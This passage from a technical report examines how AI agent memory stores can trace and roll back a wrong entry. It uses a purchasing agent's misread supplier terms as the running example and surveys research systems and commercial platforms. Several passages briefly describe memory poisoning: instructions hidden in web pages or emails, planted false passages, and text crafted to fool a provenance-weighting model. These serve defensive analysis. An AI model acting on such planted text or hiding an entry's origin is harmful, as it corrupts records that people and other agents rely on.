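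Cui and colleagues say that the rule applies a chosen order and doesn't establish truth. In one of the benchmark's examples, an early entry gives the French film director Cédric Klapisch's citizenship as France and a later one gives it as Malaysia. MemTxn answers "Malaysia", and the benchmark counts that as correct because it defines the latest statement as true. For Supplier A, the rule would choose 60 days.

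Zhou and colleagues' system, TEPA, waits for evidence before it withdraws an entry. Each entry has a count s of observations that supported it and a count f of observations that contradicted it, and TEPA estimates the chance that the entry still holds as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

TEPA revokes an entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the entry's recent success rate falls below 34% with at least three recent outcomes. The second condition can revoke an entry much sooner. An entry with three supporting observations starts at q = 0.8 and would need nine contradictions to fall below 0.3, but one success in three recent attempts is enough to revoke it under the second condition. TEPA removes revoked entries from normal use and archives them, and it can restore them if later evidence supports them.

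The main experiment had 50 runs of 160 tasks. The agent had to choose a tool, and partway through, without any announcement, the tool that had worked stopped working. Zhou and colleagues repeated this with real files and tools, ran a similar test with changing user preferences, and used MemoryAgentBench for facts that the text states outright. The first three columns give success rates after the full reversal, and the last gives the share of correct answers:

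| Memory | Tool choice | Tool choice, real files | Preferences | Stated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 29.8% | 83.7% | not reported |
| Append-only | 21.0% | 20.3% | 13.8% | 58.3% |
| Newest wins | 21.0% | 20.3% | not reported | 89.0% |
| TEPA | 95.0% | 95.0% | 87.2% | 89.0% |

After the facts changed, an agent with append-only memory did worse than one with no memory, because it kept retrieving a method that had once worked while the agent with no memory sometimes tried something else. When Zhou and colleagues switched off revocation in TEPA, its score on the first test fell to 21.1%.

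Newest-wins tied with TEPA when the text stated each new fact directly, but it did no better than append-only on tool choice, where the agent had to infer changes from failures. Newest-wins stored only successes, so the old method stayed the newest entry until the agent happened to succeed with another.

The 95% figure may not carry over to real agents, because the tool and preference tests used fixed programs in place of a language model, and a real model might not follow stale entries as consistently. TEPA also depends on sorting evidence under the right key, and its score fell to 77.7% when 20% of keys were wrong. On the longest MemoryAgentBench texts, TEPA got nothing right, while append-only memory scored 35%. In the preference test as a whole, TEPA did no better than an agent without memory.

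A third approach is to leave the conflict open. P-Mem can mark a value as contested and keep the alternatives beside it. It flagged the conflict in all 140 cases where two equally credible reports disagreed, and it answered 97.9% of questions correctly after a later check resolved the conflict. A model reading all the raw records also noticed most of the conflicts, but it answered only 57.1% correctly after the check.

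Supplier A would be a hard case for all of these systems. The email reads like a normal update, so P-Mem would probably accept it as one. TEPA could in principle learn from the supplier's complaints about late payment, but only if someone recorded each complaint as evidence against the entry on Supplier A's terms, and a clerk might just pay the invoice by hand without doing so.

### Three ways to repair the Supplier A memory

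On 30 August, the software still has 60 days as the current value, and a person has to decide how to roll back. In this example, the company kept all its versions and its log, and four of the 3,600 writes since 2 March contain the error.

Reverting the original entry takes seconds and leaves nearly everything else unchanged. It also removes one true fact, that a single order had 60-day terms, which someone should re-enter correctly. The larger problem is that the monthly summary, the supplier profile and the payment procedure still contain the wrong figure. If someone checks the repair by asking the agent for Supplier A's terms, it may well answer "30 days" while the procedure still schedules payments for day 60.

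Resetting the whole store to 2 March removes all four wrong entries, along with 3,596 others. The agent still needs some of those others. For example, if another supplier moved to a new bank in May, the agent would go back to paying the old account. If the software truncates the version history, the company would also lose the later versions it needs to investigate the original error.

The remaining option is to reset to 2 March and replay the sound writes from the log. This keeps most of the six months, but somebody has to decide which writes are sound. The original entry is easy to leave out, but the monthly summary may cover thirty suppliers and be wrong about only one. Replaying it word for word brings the error back, while skipping it loses the information about the other twenty-nine. The agent could instead rewrite the summary from the corrected entries. ActiveGraph would do this automatically,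 because the request to the model would contain different text and no longer match the recorded hash. But the new summary could differ in other ways and contain new mistakes.

Even a perfectly sorted replay restores the accurate record of paying Supplier A on day 60. The agent could infer the wrong terms from that record again unless someone adds a note explaining why those payments were late.

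## How can a stored claim be traced to its source?

A version history can show that "30 days" became "60 days" on 3 March and which program made the change, but not why. To find the reason, someone has to trace the entry back to the email, which is possible only if the software recorded the connection when it wrote the entry. Otherwise, anyone who checks the entry later can rely only on its wording, as the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out.

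### What goes into a provenance record?

The survey recommends storing the source type, time, authoring agent, supporting evidence, confidence and update history with every write, along with the operation that turned the evidence into an entry. A record along those lines for the Supplier A entry could look like this:

| Field | Value for "Supplier A's terms are 60 days" | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Supplier A's email of 3 March, with its message ID and hash | Finding the original and checking that it hasn't changed |
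| Quoted span | "You may take 60 days to pay for this order." | Comparing the entry with the evidence |
| Session | The run that processed that morning's inbox | Finding what else the agent wrote then |
| Writer | Purchasing agent | Knowing whose other entries to check |
| Model | Name and version of the language model | Finding everything a faulty model wrote |
| Time | 3 March, 09:14 | Choosing a restore point |
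| Operation | Extracted from text | Telling a reported fact from an inference |
| Parent entries | None | Tracing lineage |
| Replaces | "Supplier A's terms are 30 days" | Undoing the change |

The quote has to include "for this order", because a shorter one, such as "60 days to pay", would hide the mistake. The hash is useful only while someone still has the email. If the company deletes mail after 90 days, no one will be able to check the hash against the email by August.

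The summary, the profile and the payment procedure also each need a record that names their parent entries. If any of these records is missing, the procedure can't be traced back to the email.

Memory systems differ in how much provenance they keep. According to *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which presents a rival system, Hindsight links each fact to its source, MemGPT keeps only a raw log, and Mastra keeps no provenance once it has rewritten its observations.

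The memory system also has to pass provenance to the model. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) argues that flat-text stores obscure where a retrieved claim came from and how much factual authority it has. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) addresses this by putting each entry's identifier and trust level beside its text in the prompt.

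### Authorship, support and truth

A source reference can make an entry look as if someone has checked it. But there are three separate things to check: whether the named writer really wrote the entry, whether the cited source supports it, and whether the source is true. Any one of them can fail while the other two hold, or nearly hold:

| Case | Did the purchasing agent write it? | Does the cited source support it? | Is the source true? |
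|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads Supplier A's email | Yes | Only for one order | Yes |
| The agent accurately records new bank details from a forged email | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone with database access changes an amount the agent had copied correctly, leaving the agent's name on it | No, not in its present form | No | Yes |

Signatures and protected logs can establish who wrote a stored claim. Checking whether the source supports the claim requires comparing the two, and checking whether the claim is true requires evidence from somewhere else, such as a phone call to the supplier.

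### Does the source support the entry?

MemTxn, the system from Cui and colleagues that restores a saved map of current entries, also checks each proposed write before accepting it. The check, Ordered PatchTest, is a simple rule about words:

Support(q) = F(q) ∧ Q(e, D) ∧ [T(v) ⪯ T(e)]

Here q is the proposed entry, v is its value, e is the passage it quotes, D is the full source, and ∧ means "and". The rule has three parts:

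- **F(q):** the entry has a key, a value, a source, a position in time and a quote, and the value isn't empty.
- **Q(e, D):** the quote really occurs in the source, ignoring differences that the software normalizes away.
- **T(v) ⪯ T(e):** the words of the value all occur in the quote, in the same order, though other words may come between them.

If all three parts hold, the new value becomes current. Otherwise the store does not change. The quoted sentence from Supplier A supports the value "60 days" but not "90 days" or "not 60 days".

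Cui and colleagues tested the rule on 12 items that they had not used in development. They took 60 supported values and made 179 unsupported ones from templates, by inserting a negation (59), substituting a word from outside the source (60) or changing the word order (60). Ordered PatchTest accepted all 60 supported values and rejected all 179 unsupported ones.

Looser checks did much worse. Requiring only that 60% of the value's words appear in the quote let through all 179 bad values, and a 95% threshold still let through 64. A Qwen language model acting as judge let through 72 and rejected three good values.

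The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because each template creates the kind of mismatch that the rule is built to detect. The audit had no cases in which the agent left out words. The rule can't catch those cases, because it allows the value to omit any words in the quote. For example, it would accept the value "offer 60 days" when the quote is "We cannot offer 60 days". The Supplier A error is also an omission, so it passes.

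The rule compares the value with the quote but doesn't check the key, so a sentence about Supplier B's 60 days could support an entry filed under Supplier A. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't establish who or what a value belongs to.

It can also reject fair paraphrases. "Two months" fails because those words aren't in the email, and "pay within 60 days" fails because the email has "60 days" before "pay". An extractor that copies the source's wording avoids this problem, and its entries are easier to audit.

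Ordered PatchTest is still worth running because it takes little compute, needs no model call, and blocks values that the agent made up. To catch the Supplier A error, a person or model has to check whether the entry covers more than the email does. A stronger model would probably do this better than the Qwen judge did, but the audit doesn't test this.

### Which items count as parents?

The record of 3 March lists no parent entries, but the model probably had other entries in its context when it wrote the new one, such as the old note about 30 days. Whether those count as parents depends on the lineage rule. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, compare two such rules:

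- The **sound rule** records everything in the writer's context: the new messages, the recent conversation and every retrieved memory.
- The **attributed rule** records only the items that some method judges influential. In their experiments, these were the three context items closest in meaning to the new entry.

When a user asks an agent to forget a message, the agent also has to delete everything it derived from that message. This requires a list of what was derived from it, and someone tracing a wrong email needs the same list.

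The sound rule comes with a guarantee, which the paper calls *context confinement*. Let Cl(s) be a source s together with everything derived from it, directly or through other entries. Treat the writer as a function W(c, θ, ω) of its context c, the model's weights θ and the random choices ω it makes while generating text. The lemma then states:

*If the sources are independent of one another and the software records lineage with the sound rule, the content of everything outside Cl(s) is independent of the content of s.*

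The proof goes through the objects in the order in which the system created them:

1. Every other source is independent of s by assumption.
2. Take a derived entry outside Cl(s). None of its parents can be in Cl(s), because then the entry would be in Cl(s) too.
3. Those parents are everything the writer saw, and the earlier steps have shown that none of them depends on s.
4. The entry is a function of that context, the weights and the random choices, so it doesn't depend on s either.

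This method requires no knowledge of how the model reasons, because the software only has to record what went into the prompt. If the assumptions hold, an investigator can list every entry that the email of 3 March could have affected and leave the rest alone.

Ameur and colleagues note that the lemma doesn't cover what the weights already contain, information that other sources repeat, or copies that left the system earlier. Repetition is common in business email, where a reply often quotes the whole previous message.

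The independence assumption is even harder to meet for an agent that acts. Suppose the purchasing agent pays Supplier A on day 60 because of the March email, and later reads a bank statement that shows the payment. The statement enters memory as a new source with no parents, even though the email led to the payment it shows. If the agent then infers 60-day terms from the statement, that entry would be outside the email's recorded lineage. To include it, the software would have to log which entries led to each payment and link the statement back to them.

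The attributed rule gives no guarantee even under ideal assumptions. Ameur and colleagues planted 35 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and had a small model write memories from them. They then erased each secret along with the memories recorded as derived from it. Under the attributed rule, the topic of 3 of the 35 secrets survived in a derived memory, though no exact code did. These misses occurred because the model included a planted message in a summary and the attribution method did not detect it. When a larger model wrote the memories, the topics of 13 of 71 secrets survived. Under the sound rule, nothing survived with either model.

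Picking the three closest items as parents is a crude form of attribution, and a better method would presumably miss fewer parents. A monthly summary of thirty suppliers, for example, has far more than three real parents. But the sound rule lists many parents, an average of 24.8 per entry in the small model's run, which makes repair more work. Erasing the 35 secrets removed 526 objects under the sound rule and 56 under the attributed one.

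Ouyang and Hou's record has room for both kinds of information, because it stores a list of parents with a weight from 0 to 1 for each. They describe three ways to set the weights:

- Give every item in the context a weight of 1, which amounts to the sound rule.
- Ask a second language model how much each item influenced the new entry.
- Read the weights from the writing model's attention, the internal values that control how much it draws on each part of its context. This requires access to the model's internals.

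When Ouyang and Hou's software checks whether an entry descends from untrusted material, it ignores parents whose weight is at or below a threshold. If no parent exceeds the threshold, the software treats the entry as trusted by default. An attacker could therefore hide where an entry came from by writing text that causes the scoring model to give low scores.

It is probably safest to store the full list of parents and use the weights only to decide where to look first. At 16 bytes per identifier, 25 parents take up 400 bytes.

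### Can someone alter the log?

A provenance record is only as reliable as its storage. Munirathinam (2026) acknowledges this in the threat model for *memorywire*, an open-source memory interface. The software only appends entries to its audit log, but nothing in the database enforces this. The log is stored in an ordinary SQLite file, so anyone with write access to the file can change or delete entries. Munirathinam plans to link the entries with hashes and export them to locked storage, but the version described does neither.

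In a *hash chain*, each line includes a hash that covers its own content and the previous line's hash:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the content of line i and H is the hash function. If an employee who had approved the 60-day note later changed the line of 3 March to remove their name, the line's content would no longer match its hash. Correcting that hash would break the link to the next line, and so on to the end of the log. But a program can recompute all those hashes in moments, so a chain is weak protection against someone who controls the whole file. Signatures and external copies make it stronger:

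| Protection | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Exposes an isolated change to an old line | An attacker recomputes every later hash |
| Signature on each line | Nobody can forge a line without the writer's private key | An attacker steals the key, or deletes the newest lines |
| Latest hash stored elsewhere | Exposes a log that someone has rebuilt or cut short | An attacker changes lines added since the last export, or controls the other copy too |

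*MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) combines hash chains with signatures to protect changes to a memory's retrieval weight, which affects how often the agent retrieves it. In an isolated database, Saidi altered a stored change, a signature, a current weight and the record of which key had signed, and the verifier detected all four alterations. Each signed change took about 4.9 milliseconds and 966 bytes. At that rate, the purchasing agent's 3,600 writes would take about 18 seconds and 3.5 megabytes in total, which is too little overhead to justify omitting this protection.

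Saidi lists limits that apply to most such designs. An attacker with a stolen key can authorize malicious changes until someone revokes the key. A database administrator can still rewrite the stored data, and the verifier can detect this only if its own trusted records survive. An attacker who replaces both the database and those records can present a forgery that passes every check.

A log that nobody may alter can conflict with a legitimate deletion request. Ouyang and Hou's log holds hashes instead of the entries. To delete an entry, the software adds a marker with the entry's identifier and the reason, and leaves the old hash in place. Anyone can then verify that the entry existed and that someone removed it. The hashes form a *Merkle tree*, in which each hash covers the two below it, so a reviewer can confirm that an entry belongs to the log without having the whole log.

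Signatures and chains don't make an entry accurate. A signature shows that the holder of a key approved a particular text, and a valid chain shows that the text hasn't changed since. The purchasing agent would have put a valid signature on "Supplier A's terms are 60 days". An attacker can also plant text on a web page and wait for the agent to summarize it. The agent then signs the summary as its own work, and Ouyang and Hou note that checking signatures alone can't distinguish it from a harmless one.

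In Saidi's own test, the system received 500 deliberately false passages, authenticated all of them correctly and stored them. A separate classifier later labeled all 500 as likely poison, and that label, not the signature, kept them out of the agent's answers. Saidi had tuned the classifier on the same material, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would detect new attacks.

### Checking the source again before use

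The checks so far happen when the agent writes an entry or when someone investigates it. An agent can also reopen the source each time it is about to rely on the entry. GitHub (2026) built the memory of Copilot, its programming assistant, around this idea. Copilot stores each fact about a codebase with citations to the lines of code that support it. One example is a rule that a version number must match in three places, stored with the file and line for each.

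GitHub instructs the agent to read the cited lines in the current branch before using a stored fact. If the code contradicts the fact, or the cited lines don't exist, the agent is encouraged to store a corrected version. If the lines support the fact and it is useful, the agent can store it again with a new date. GitHub chose this over a background service that would clean up old memories, reasoning that a fact is hard to find but easy to verify. The check takes a few short reads and added no significant delay in GitHub's tests.

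GitHub also planted memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that the agents noticed the contradictions and corrected the memories in every test case, but doesn't give the number of cases. In a separate trial, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. The trial tested the whole memory system, so it doesn't show how much the checking contributed.

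This method suits code unusually well. When a claim describes what a program currently contains, the program is both the cited source and the final authority, so one reading shows whether the source supports the claim and whether the claim is true. Personal preferences have no such authority, so although Copilot stores them with citations that may include the user's own words, GitHub's documentation says it relies on its "best judgment" about whether they still apply.

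If the agent reopened the email each time it scheduled a payment to Supplier A, it would have more chances to notice "for this order" than if it checked only once in March. But the same model might misread the sentence again, and the email wouldn't show any later change in terms. Checking the signed contract would be more informative.

The check also has to go back further than the immediate parent. By summer the agent is following the payment procedure, whose immediate parent is the supplier profile. If it checks only the profile, it will find "60 days" there and conclude that the procedure is well supported.

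### Is there a shared format for provenance?

Provenance can also get lost when a company moves its agent's memory from one product to another, because each product stores provenance differently. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a general model that describes where any piece of data came from in terms of entities (such as an email), activities (such as extraction) and agents (such as the program that did the extraction). PROV wasn't designed for agent memory, but several people have recently proposed formats that are.

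*Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal. Every version of an entry would have to carry provenance, including its source, the responsible actor, the evidence and any parent it was transformed from. Changing the provenance would itself create a new version, so nobody could remove the source without leaving a record. Hashes and signatures are optional.

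The proposal also keeps an entry's review status separate from its provenance. An entry can be unverified, corroborated, disputed or rejected, and normal retrieval would return only corroborated entries. Infantado and Leroux state that a corroborated entry isn't guaranteed to be true. Under these defaults, normal retrieval would have excluded the Supplier A entry until someone reviewed it, though a hurried reviewer could have approved it.

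The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is not a standard, and it expires on 20 January 2027 unless its authors renew or replace it.

Munirathinam's memorywire is also a draft, and its source field is optional. Of the five existing storage systems it connects to, two store the source in its own field. For the other three, memorywire has to put the source in general-purpose metadata. Google Cloud's Open Knowledge Format has fields for provenance and trust, but *MELD* (2026) notes that it tracks status for each concept instead of each claim. If the concept were Supplier A, the company couldn't mark the payment terms as withdrawn without also withdrawing the supplier's correct address.

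## What can developers inspect and undo on current platforms?

A company that builds its purchasing agent on a commercial platform can restore only what that platform keeps. Most platforms let developers undo part of a conversation, but undoing a change to persistent memory takes a separate tool, which some platforms lack.

The comparison below draws on current developer guides: Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, Google's *Rewind sessions for agents*, OpenAI's *Sessions* and *Agent memory*, and Microsoft's *Create and use memory in Foundry Agent Service (preview)*. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) and OpenAI's Agents SDK are programming toolkits for building agents.

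| Tool | What has versions | Provenance | How to restore | How long old versions last | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic memory stores | Each memory file | The session, user, API key or service account behind each change | Write the old text back | 30 days from writing, longer for recent versions of a live memory | Restoring a whole store in one step |
| Google Cloud Memory Bank | Each memory | Extracted facts, plus labels the developer adds | Rollback command, one memory at a time | 365 days from creation by default, 48 hours once the memory is gone | Changes made while revisions are off |
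| Google ADK rewind | A session's state and files | Log of all requests | Rewind to before a chosen request | No limit given | User-level and app-level state, outside systems |
| OpenAI Agents SDK sessions | Conversation branches, in one session type | The conversation itself | Remove the latest items, clear everything, or branch | Depends on the developer's storage | Long-term memory files |
| OpenAI Agents SDK memory files | Nothing, apart from saved workspaces | Conversation summaries | Resume from a saved workspace | Depends on the developer's storage | History of single entries |
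| Microsoft Foundry memory (preview) | Nothing | Whose memory it is, its type, its last update | Retype the old text | No old versions | History of any kind |

### Undoing a conversation leaves memory alone

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Sessions overview* defines a session as the sequence of messages and actions in one continuing interaction, and treats sessions as source material for long-term memory. ADK lets a developer rewind a session to the point before a chosen request. If a user has made requests A, B and C and the developer picks B, ADK restores the session's state and files to how they were before B and leaves B and C out of what the model reads next. Both requests stay in the log, so an investigator can still see what happened. This is an improvement on ChronoMem, which deletes later versions.

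If a developer had noticed the Supplier A mistake within minutes on 3 March and rewound the session, the model would no longer see the email. But if Memory Bank had already extracted "60 days" from the conversation, that entry would remain and the next session could load it. IQ AI, which publishes a separate TypeScript version of the kit, warns that rewinding doesn't affect memory services. Google advises against rewinding an active session because the rewind doesn't happen in a single transaction.

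OpenAI's toolkit has a similar gap. A developer can remove the last question and answer from a session, but doing so after the run probably won't keep them out of long-term memory. The software that writes long-term memory appends each finished run to a separate file, then turns that file into memories when the agent's sandbox closes.

Conversely, if someone corrects the store while the purchasing agent is mid-task, the model may still have "60 days" in its context window from an earlier read. It is safer to repair the memory first and then start new sessions.

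### Anthropic's memory stores

An Anthropic memory store is a collection of text files that an agent reads and writes with its ordinary file tools. Every change adds a version, which nobody can alter except by redacting it. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, each version records details including who made the change and whether it created, modified or deleted the memory. If an agent made the change, the version identifies the session but not the person who started it.

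Anthropic keeps session transcripts until the developer deletes them, and a session's events include the agent's reads and writes of memory. An investigator could go from the 3 March version to the session that wrote it, and find both the email and any memory files the agent had opened beforehand. This is fairly good provenance for a system that doesn't require anyone to fill in a source field, but it works only while both the version and the transcript exist.

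Anthropic's announcement of the feature promised rollback, but the service has no restore command. A developer does it by hand:

1. List the versions of the file and choose one from before 3 March.
2. Retrieve the text of that version.
3. Write the text back to the file, or create the file again if someone has deleted it.

When restoring an existing file, the developer can include a hash of its current text in the last step, so that the update fails if the agent has changed the file in the meantime. The restored text becomes a new version, so the wrong one stays in the history as evidence. Returning a whole store to its state on 2 March would mean repeating these steps for every file that has changed since then, and a store can hold 10,000 files. Anthropic documents no way to restore them all in one transaction, so an agent that kept working during the repair could read a mixture of restored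 and unrestored files.

Developers can also redact an old version, for example to remove a leaked password from the history. Redaction erases the version's text, file path, size and hash, so it can no longer be restored, but keeps the record of who made the change and when. Developers have to replace or delete the current version before they can redact it.

Developers can also attach a store as read-only, and the file system then rejects any write. Anthropic warned in an earlier edition of the guide that stores are writable by default. It said an attacker who hides instructions in a web page or an email could get malicious text into memory, which later sessions would trust. If the company had kept its suppliers' contract terms in a read-only store, the March email couldn't have overwritten "30 days". The agent could still have written "60 days" in its own store, but the two stores would then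 contradict each other, and someone might notice.

Anthropic changed the interface in July 2026 but kept the 30-day retention period. The exception to it now looks narrower. The earlier guide said that "the recent versions" would be kept regardless of age, but the current one says this only for memories that haven't been deleted. Deleting a file doesn't delete its versions, but the 30-day limit then applies to them. Deleting the whole store removes everything.

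Anthropic's "dreaming" sessions write a consolidated copy of a memory store and leave the original unchanged, which provides another kind of restore point. Anthropic suggests that developers then archive or delete the original. Archiving is better for developers who may need to check later what the consolidation changed.

### Google's Memory Bank

When a developer sends Memory Bank a conversation, it extracts facts, compares them with the memories already stored for the same user or other scope, and creates, updates or deletes memories. Each change adds a revision. If the change came from a conversation, the revision contains both the extracted facts and the merged text.

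Suppose the old memory was "Supplier A delivers on Tuesdays and its terms are 30 days". The revision of 3 March would show the extracted fact, "Supplier A's terms are 60 days", and the merged result, "Supplier A delivers on Tuesdays and its terms are 60 days". An investigator could see that the merge had worked correctly and the mistake was already in the extracted fact. They would then have a reason to check what else the extraction step had shortened that week.

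The revision doesn't include the email. A developer can attach labels, such as the email's ID, and later filter revisions by label. But labels are optional, and the documented search covers only one memory's revisions at a time. To find everything that came from one email, a developer would have to run it on every memory in the bank.

Rollback is simpler in Google Cloud's Memory Bank than on Anthropic's service, because a single command returns a memory to a chosen revision. When Memory Bank updates or deletes a memory based on a conversation, its response includes the ID of the previous revision, so a program can undo the change immediately. Google Cloud documents no command that rolls back several memories at once.

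Developers can switch revisions off for the whole bank or for single requests, and changes made that way leave no history. A less obvious risk is that Memory Bank automatically deletes memories it classifies as invalidated by new information, and a deleted memory's revisions remain available for at most 48 hours. If it had deleted "30 days" because of the email, the company would have had until 5 March at the latest to recover it.

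### Services without a version history

OpenAI's long-term memory for the Agents SDK is a folder of files in the agent's workspace. A model writes a summary and raw notes about each conversation. An agent then consolidates the notes into an index file, MEMORY.md, and a short summary that the software loads at the start of every run. The memory lasts only if the developer keeps the workspace or a snapshot of it. By default, the agent can correct outdated information in MEMORY.md during a run, but OpenAI doesn't describe any history for recovering the old text.

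The raw notes also have a limit, which OpenAI's example sets at 128. Beyond it, the software removes the notes from the oldest conversations. An agent that had one conversation a day would lose the note of 3 March around 9 July, but "60 days" could still be in MEMORY.md. An investigator on 30 August would have to rely on the conversation summary, if it had survived.

Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service, whose memory feature is still in preview, lets developers create, read, edit and delete individual entries. Microsoft's *Making agent memory more reliable, transparent, and production-ready* (2026) introduces a web portal page for doing this by hand. The page makes mistakes easier to see, but an edit replaces the old text. Developers who want a history have to build one, for instance by saving the list of changes that the service returns after each update. Microsoft recommends recording all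 deletions in a tamper-evident audit trail.

Foundry can also give entries an expiry time. Unlike a retention window, which removes old versions, this removes the current entry. With the 30 days used in Microsoft's example, the Supplier A entry would disappear on 2 April unless an update restarted the 30-day period. By April, however, the agent would probably have copied the figure into its March summary, which has its own expiry time.

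Microsoft's Agent Framework can keep memory as Markdown files. Developers can put the folder under Git themselves and get much the same history as Letta's MemFS provides.

### Would "30 days" still be there on 30 August?

The rule that the detection delay D must be shorter than the retention window R starts the clock when a newer version replaces the old one. Anthropic and Google Cloud start it earlier, when the old version is first saved. A version therefore uses up part of its window while it is still current. If T is the time it had been current before something replaced it, the version survives until discovery only if

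T + D < R.

With Google Cloud's default of 365 days and a delay of 180 days, T has to be less than 185 days. The agent must have saved "30 days" after 30 August of the previous year. The outcome for Supplier A depends on details like these:

| Situation | Can the company restore "30 days" on 30 August? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, file unchanged since 3 March | Probably, as a recent version of a live memory |
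| Anthropic, file rewritten every week | Probably not |
| Google Cloud, "30 days" saved the previous October | Yes, for about another month |
| Google Cloud, "30 days" saved two years earlier | No |
| Google Cloud, old memory deleted on 3 March | No, not since 5 March |
| Google Cloud, revisions off | No |
| OpenAI memory files | Only from a workspace saved before 3 March |
| Microsoft Foundry memory | No |

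Google Cloud's default expiry for revisions is worst for memories that rarely change. If the "30 days" memory had been two years old, its revision would have expired a year before the email arrived. The memory itself would still have been correct on 2 March, but once the email changed it, there would have been no earlier revision to restore, even if someone had spotted the mistake that afternoon. Google Cloud documents no exception for a memory's latest revisions.

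Anthropic's exception has the opposite effect. A file with only two versions will probably keep both, although Anthropic doesn't specify how many versions count as recent. A file that changes often is more likely to lose its older versions. If the agent added a note about Supplier A to the same file every week, there would be about 26 versions newer than the last clean one.

The facts a company most needs to protect, such as payment terms, bank details and tax numbers, tend to change rarely. A company on Google Cloud should therefore set a longer lifetime for revisions. A company on Anthropic's service can export versions before they expire, as Anthropic advises. The purchasing agent's log is so small that storage costs shouldn't stop a single company from doing this. Old versions may contain personal data, though, so the company has to protect the exported copies and apply deletion requests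 to them.

### Rollback is rare in research too

Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 269 cover retrieval, 200 writing, 127 updating, 88 auditing and 66 forgetting. Only 27, or about 6%, offer any rollback mechanism.

The figure of 27 works combines three different abilities: restoring a stored fact, backing out of a half-finished task, and reversing an effect outside the system, such as a payment. According to the survey, 27 is probably too low for the first and too high for the last. None of the 27 works reports how often recovery succeeds, how much memory it loses or what it costs. The survey covers only selected literature, so the exact share means little, but the gap between retrieval and rollback is too wide for the selection of papers to explain.

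Commercial services may be somewhat ahead of the literature on the simplest kind of rollback. Keeping old copies of a text is ordinary database work, so researchers have little reason to publish on it. Anthropic and Google Cloud don't publish success rates for repairs.

Some memory software lacks even a stable identifier for each entry. Munirathinam tested whether one set of commands, memorywire, would work on five storage systems: sqlite-vec, pgvector, mem0, Letta and Cognee. Each system was tested on 16 scenarios, and Munirathinam reports 68 passes, 12 skips and no failures across the 80 tests. However, a scenario that a system was known not to support counted as a skip rather than a failure.

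Cognee accounted for half of the skips. It assigns each record an internal ID but doesn't return that ID through its public command for adding records. Memorywire's connector generates its own ID, which Cognee can't match to any record, so a command to delete that ID does nothing. The tests for expiring entries by age and merging duplicates were skipped for the same reason. A company using this setup could know which entry about Supplier A was wrong and still be unable to remove it by ID. The missing ID also weakens provenance and lineage tracking, which depend on identifying particular entries.

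The tests also exposed a problem with Memorywire's command for expiring entries. By default, the command deletes every entry that matches a given rule. If the rule is empty, the connectors for mem0, Letta and Cognee treat every entry as a match, so a cleanup script with a missing setting could delete good memories along with the entry it was meant to remove. Munirathinam calls this "a real footgun" and wants a later version of the format to require an error message instead.

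### When a whole team shares the error

A wrong entry can affect several agents when they share a memory store. In August 2026, Tencent launched a beta of Team Memory, which lets a team's agents read from a common store. The store holds facts and preferences from conversations, procedures, documents, and maps of a codebase. New items are private by default, but their owner can share them with the team, selected people or roles, or one agent.

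If the purchasing agent shared its note about Supplier A, the accounts agent might use it to forecast cash and a colleague's agent might quote it in a negotiation. Each could then copy the figure into its own notes. Kerner (2026) reports in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* that Tencent's documentation covers the ownership, version and status of each item, but does not explain how to correct or expire a fact that other agents have already used, or what happens when two agents' memories disagree. Austin Green, a developer Kerner quotes, expects shared memory to go wrong faster than a single agent's, because a stale entry reaches people who never saw the session that produced it.

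With more readers, someone could also catch the error sooner, since a person in accounts may know Supplier A's real terms. That helps only if this person sees the claim itself, not just a forecast based on it, and can correct the shared entry.

Tencent's management console offers a starting point for tracing because it shows each item's source, version and usage, according to the company's own announcement, carried by AAP as *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days*. If "usage" lists which agents read the item and when, an operator could work out which agents' notes to check, but a bare count of reads would be much less helpful.

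Anthropic suggests a more cautious arrangement, with a read-only store for the whole organization and a separate writable store for each user. Anthropic presents this as access control, but it also limits how errors spread. The purchasing agent's misreading would stay in its own store unless a person copied it into the shared one. If that person made the same mistake, every agent would still receive it.

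## What can users see and correct?

People who use a finished assistant usually can't reach the version history that its developers have. They get a settings page and whatever the assistant shows them in conversation. Suppose the company's head of purchasing had used an ordinary AI assistant instead of a custom agent, and it had stored "Supplier A's terms are 60 days" in the same way. Anyone trying to find and fix the entry would then depend on the assistant's memory controls.

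### Viewing, editing and restoring

The comparison below draws on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and several guides from Microsoft. The last row covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version of Copilot. Its memory is still in preview.

| Assistant | What users can view | Can they edit it? | Old versions | Link to the source | After the user deletes a chat |
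|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary, or a list of saved memories | Yes | For saved memories, on some plans | Sources under some replies | Saved memories made from it may remain |
| Claude | Every topic it has stored | Yes | Not mentioned | Citations when it searches old chats | Topics made from it remain |
| Gemini | A summary, plus saved instructions | Yes | Not mentioned | A label on replies that used saved instructions | Gemini stops using that chat, but saved instructions remain |
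| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Saved memories | The guides describe only deletion | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Saved memories remain, but inferred details go within seven days once no chat contains them |

ChatGPT's version history applies to saved memories, the older system in which each memory is a separate item. OpenAI doesn't say how far back the history goes, so users can't tell whether it would cover a delay of 180 days. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, but it doesn't offer users a way to restore memories from them.

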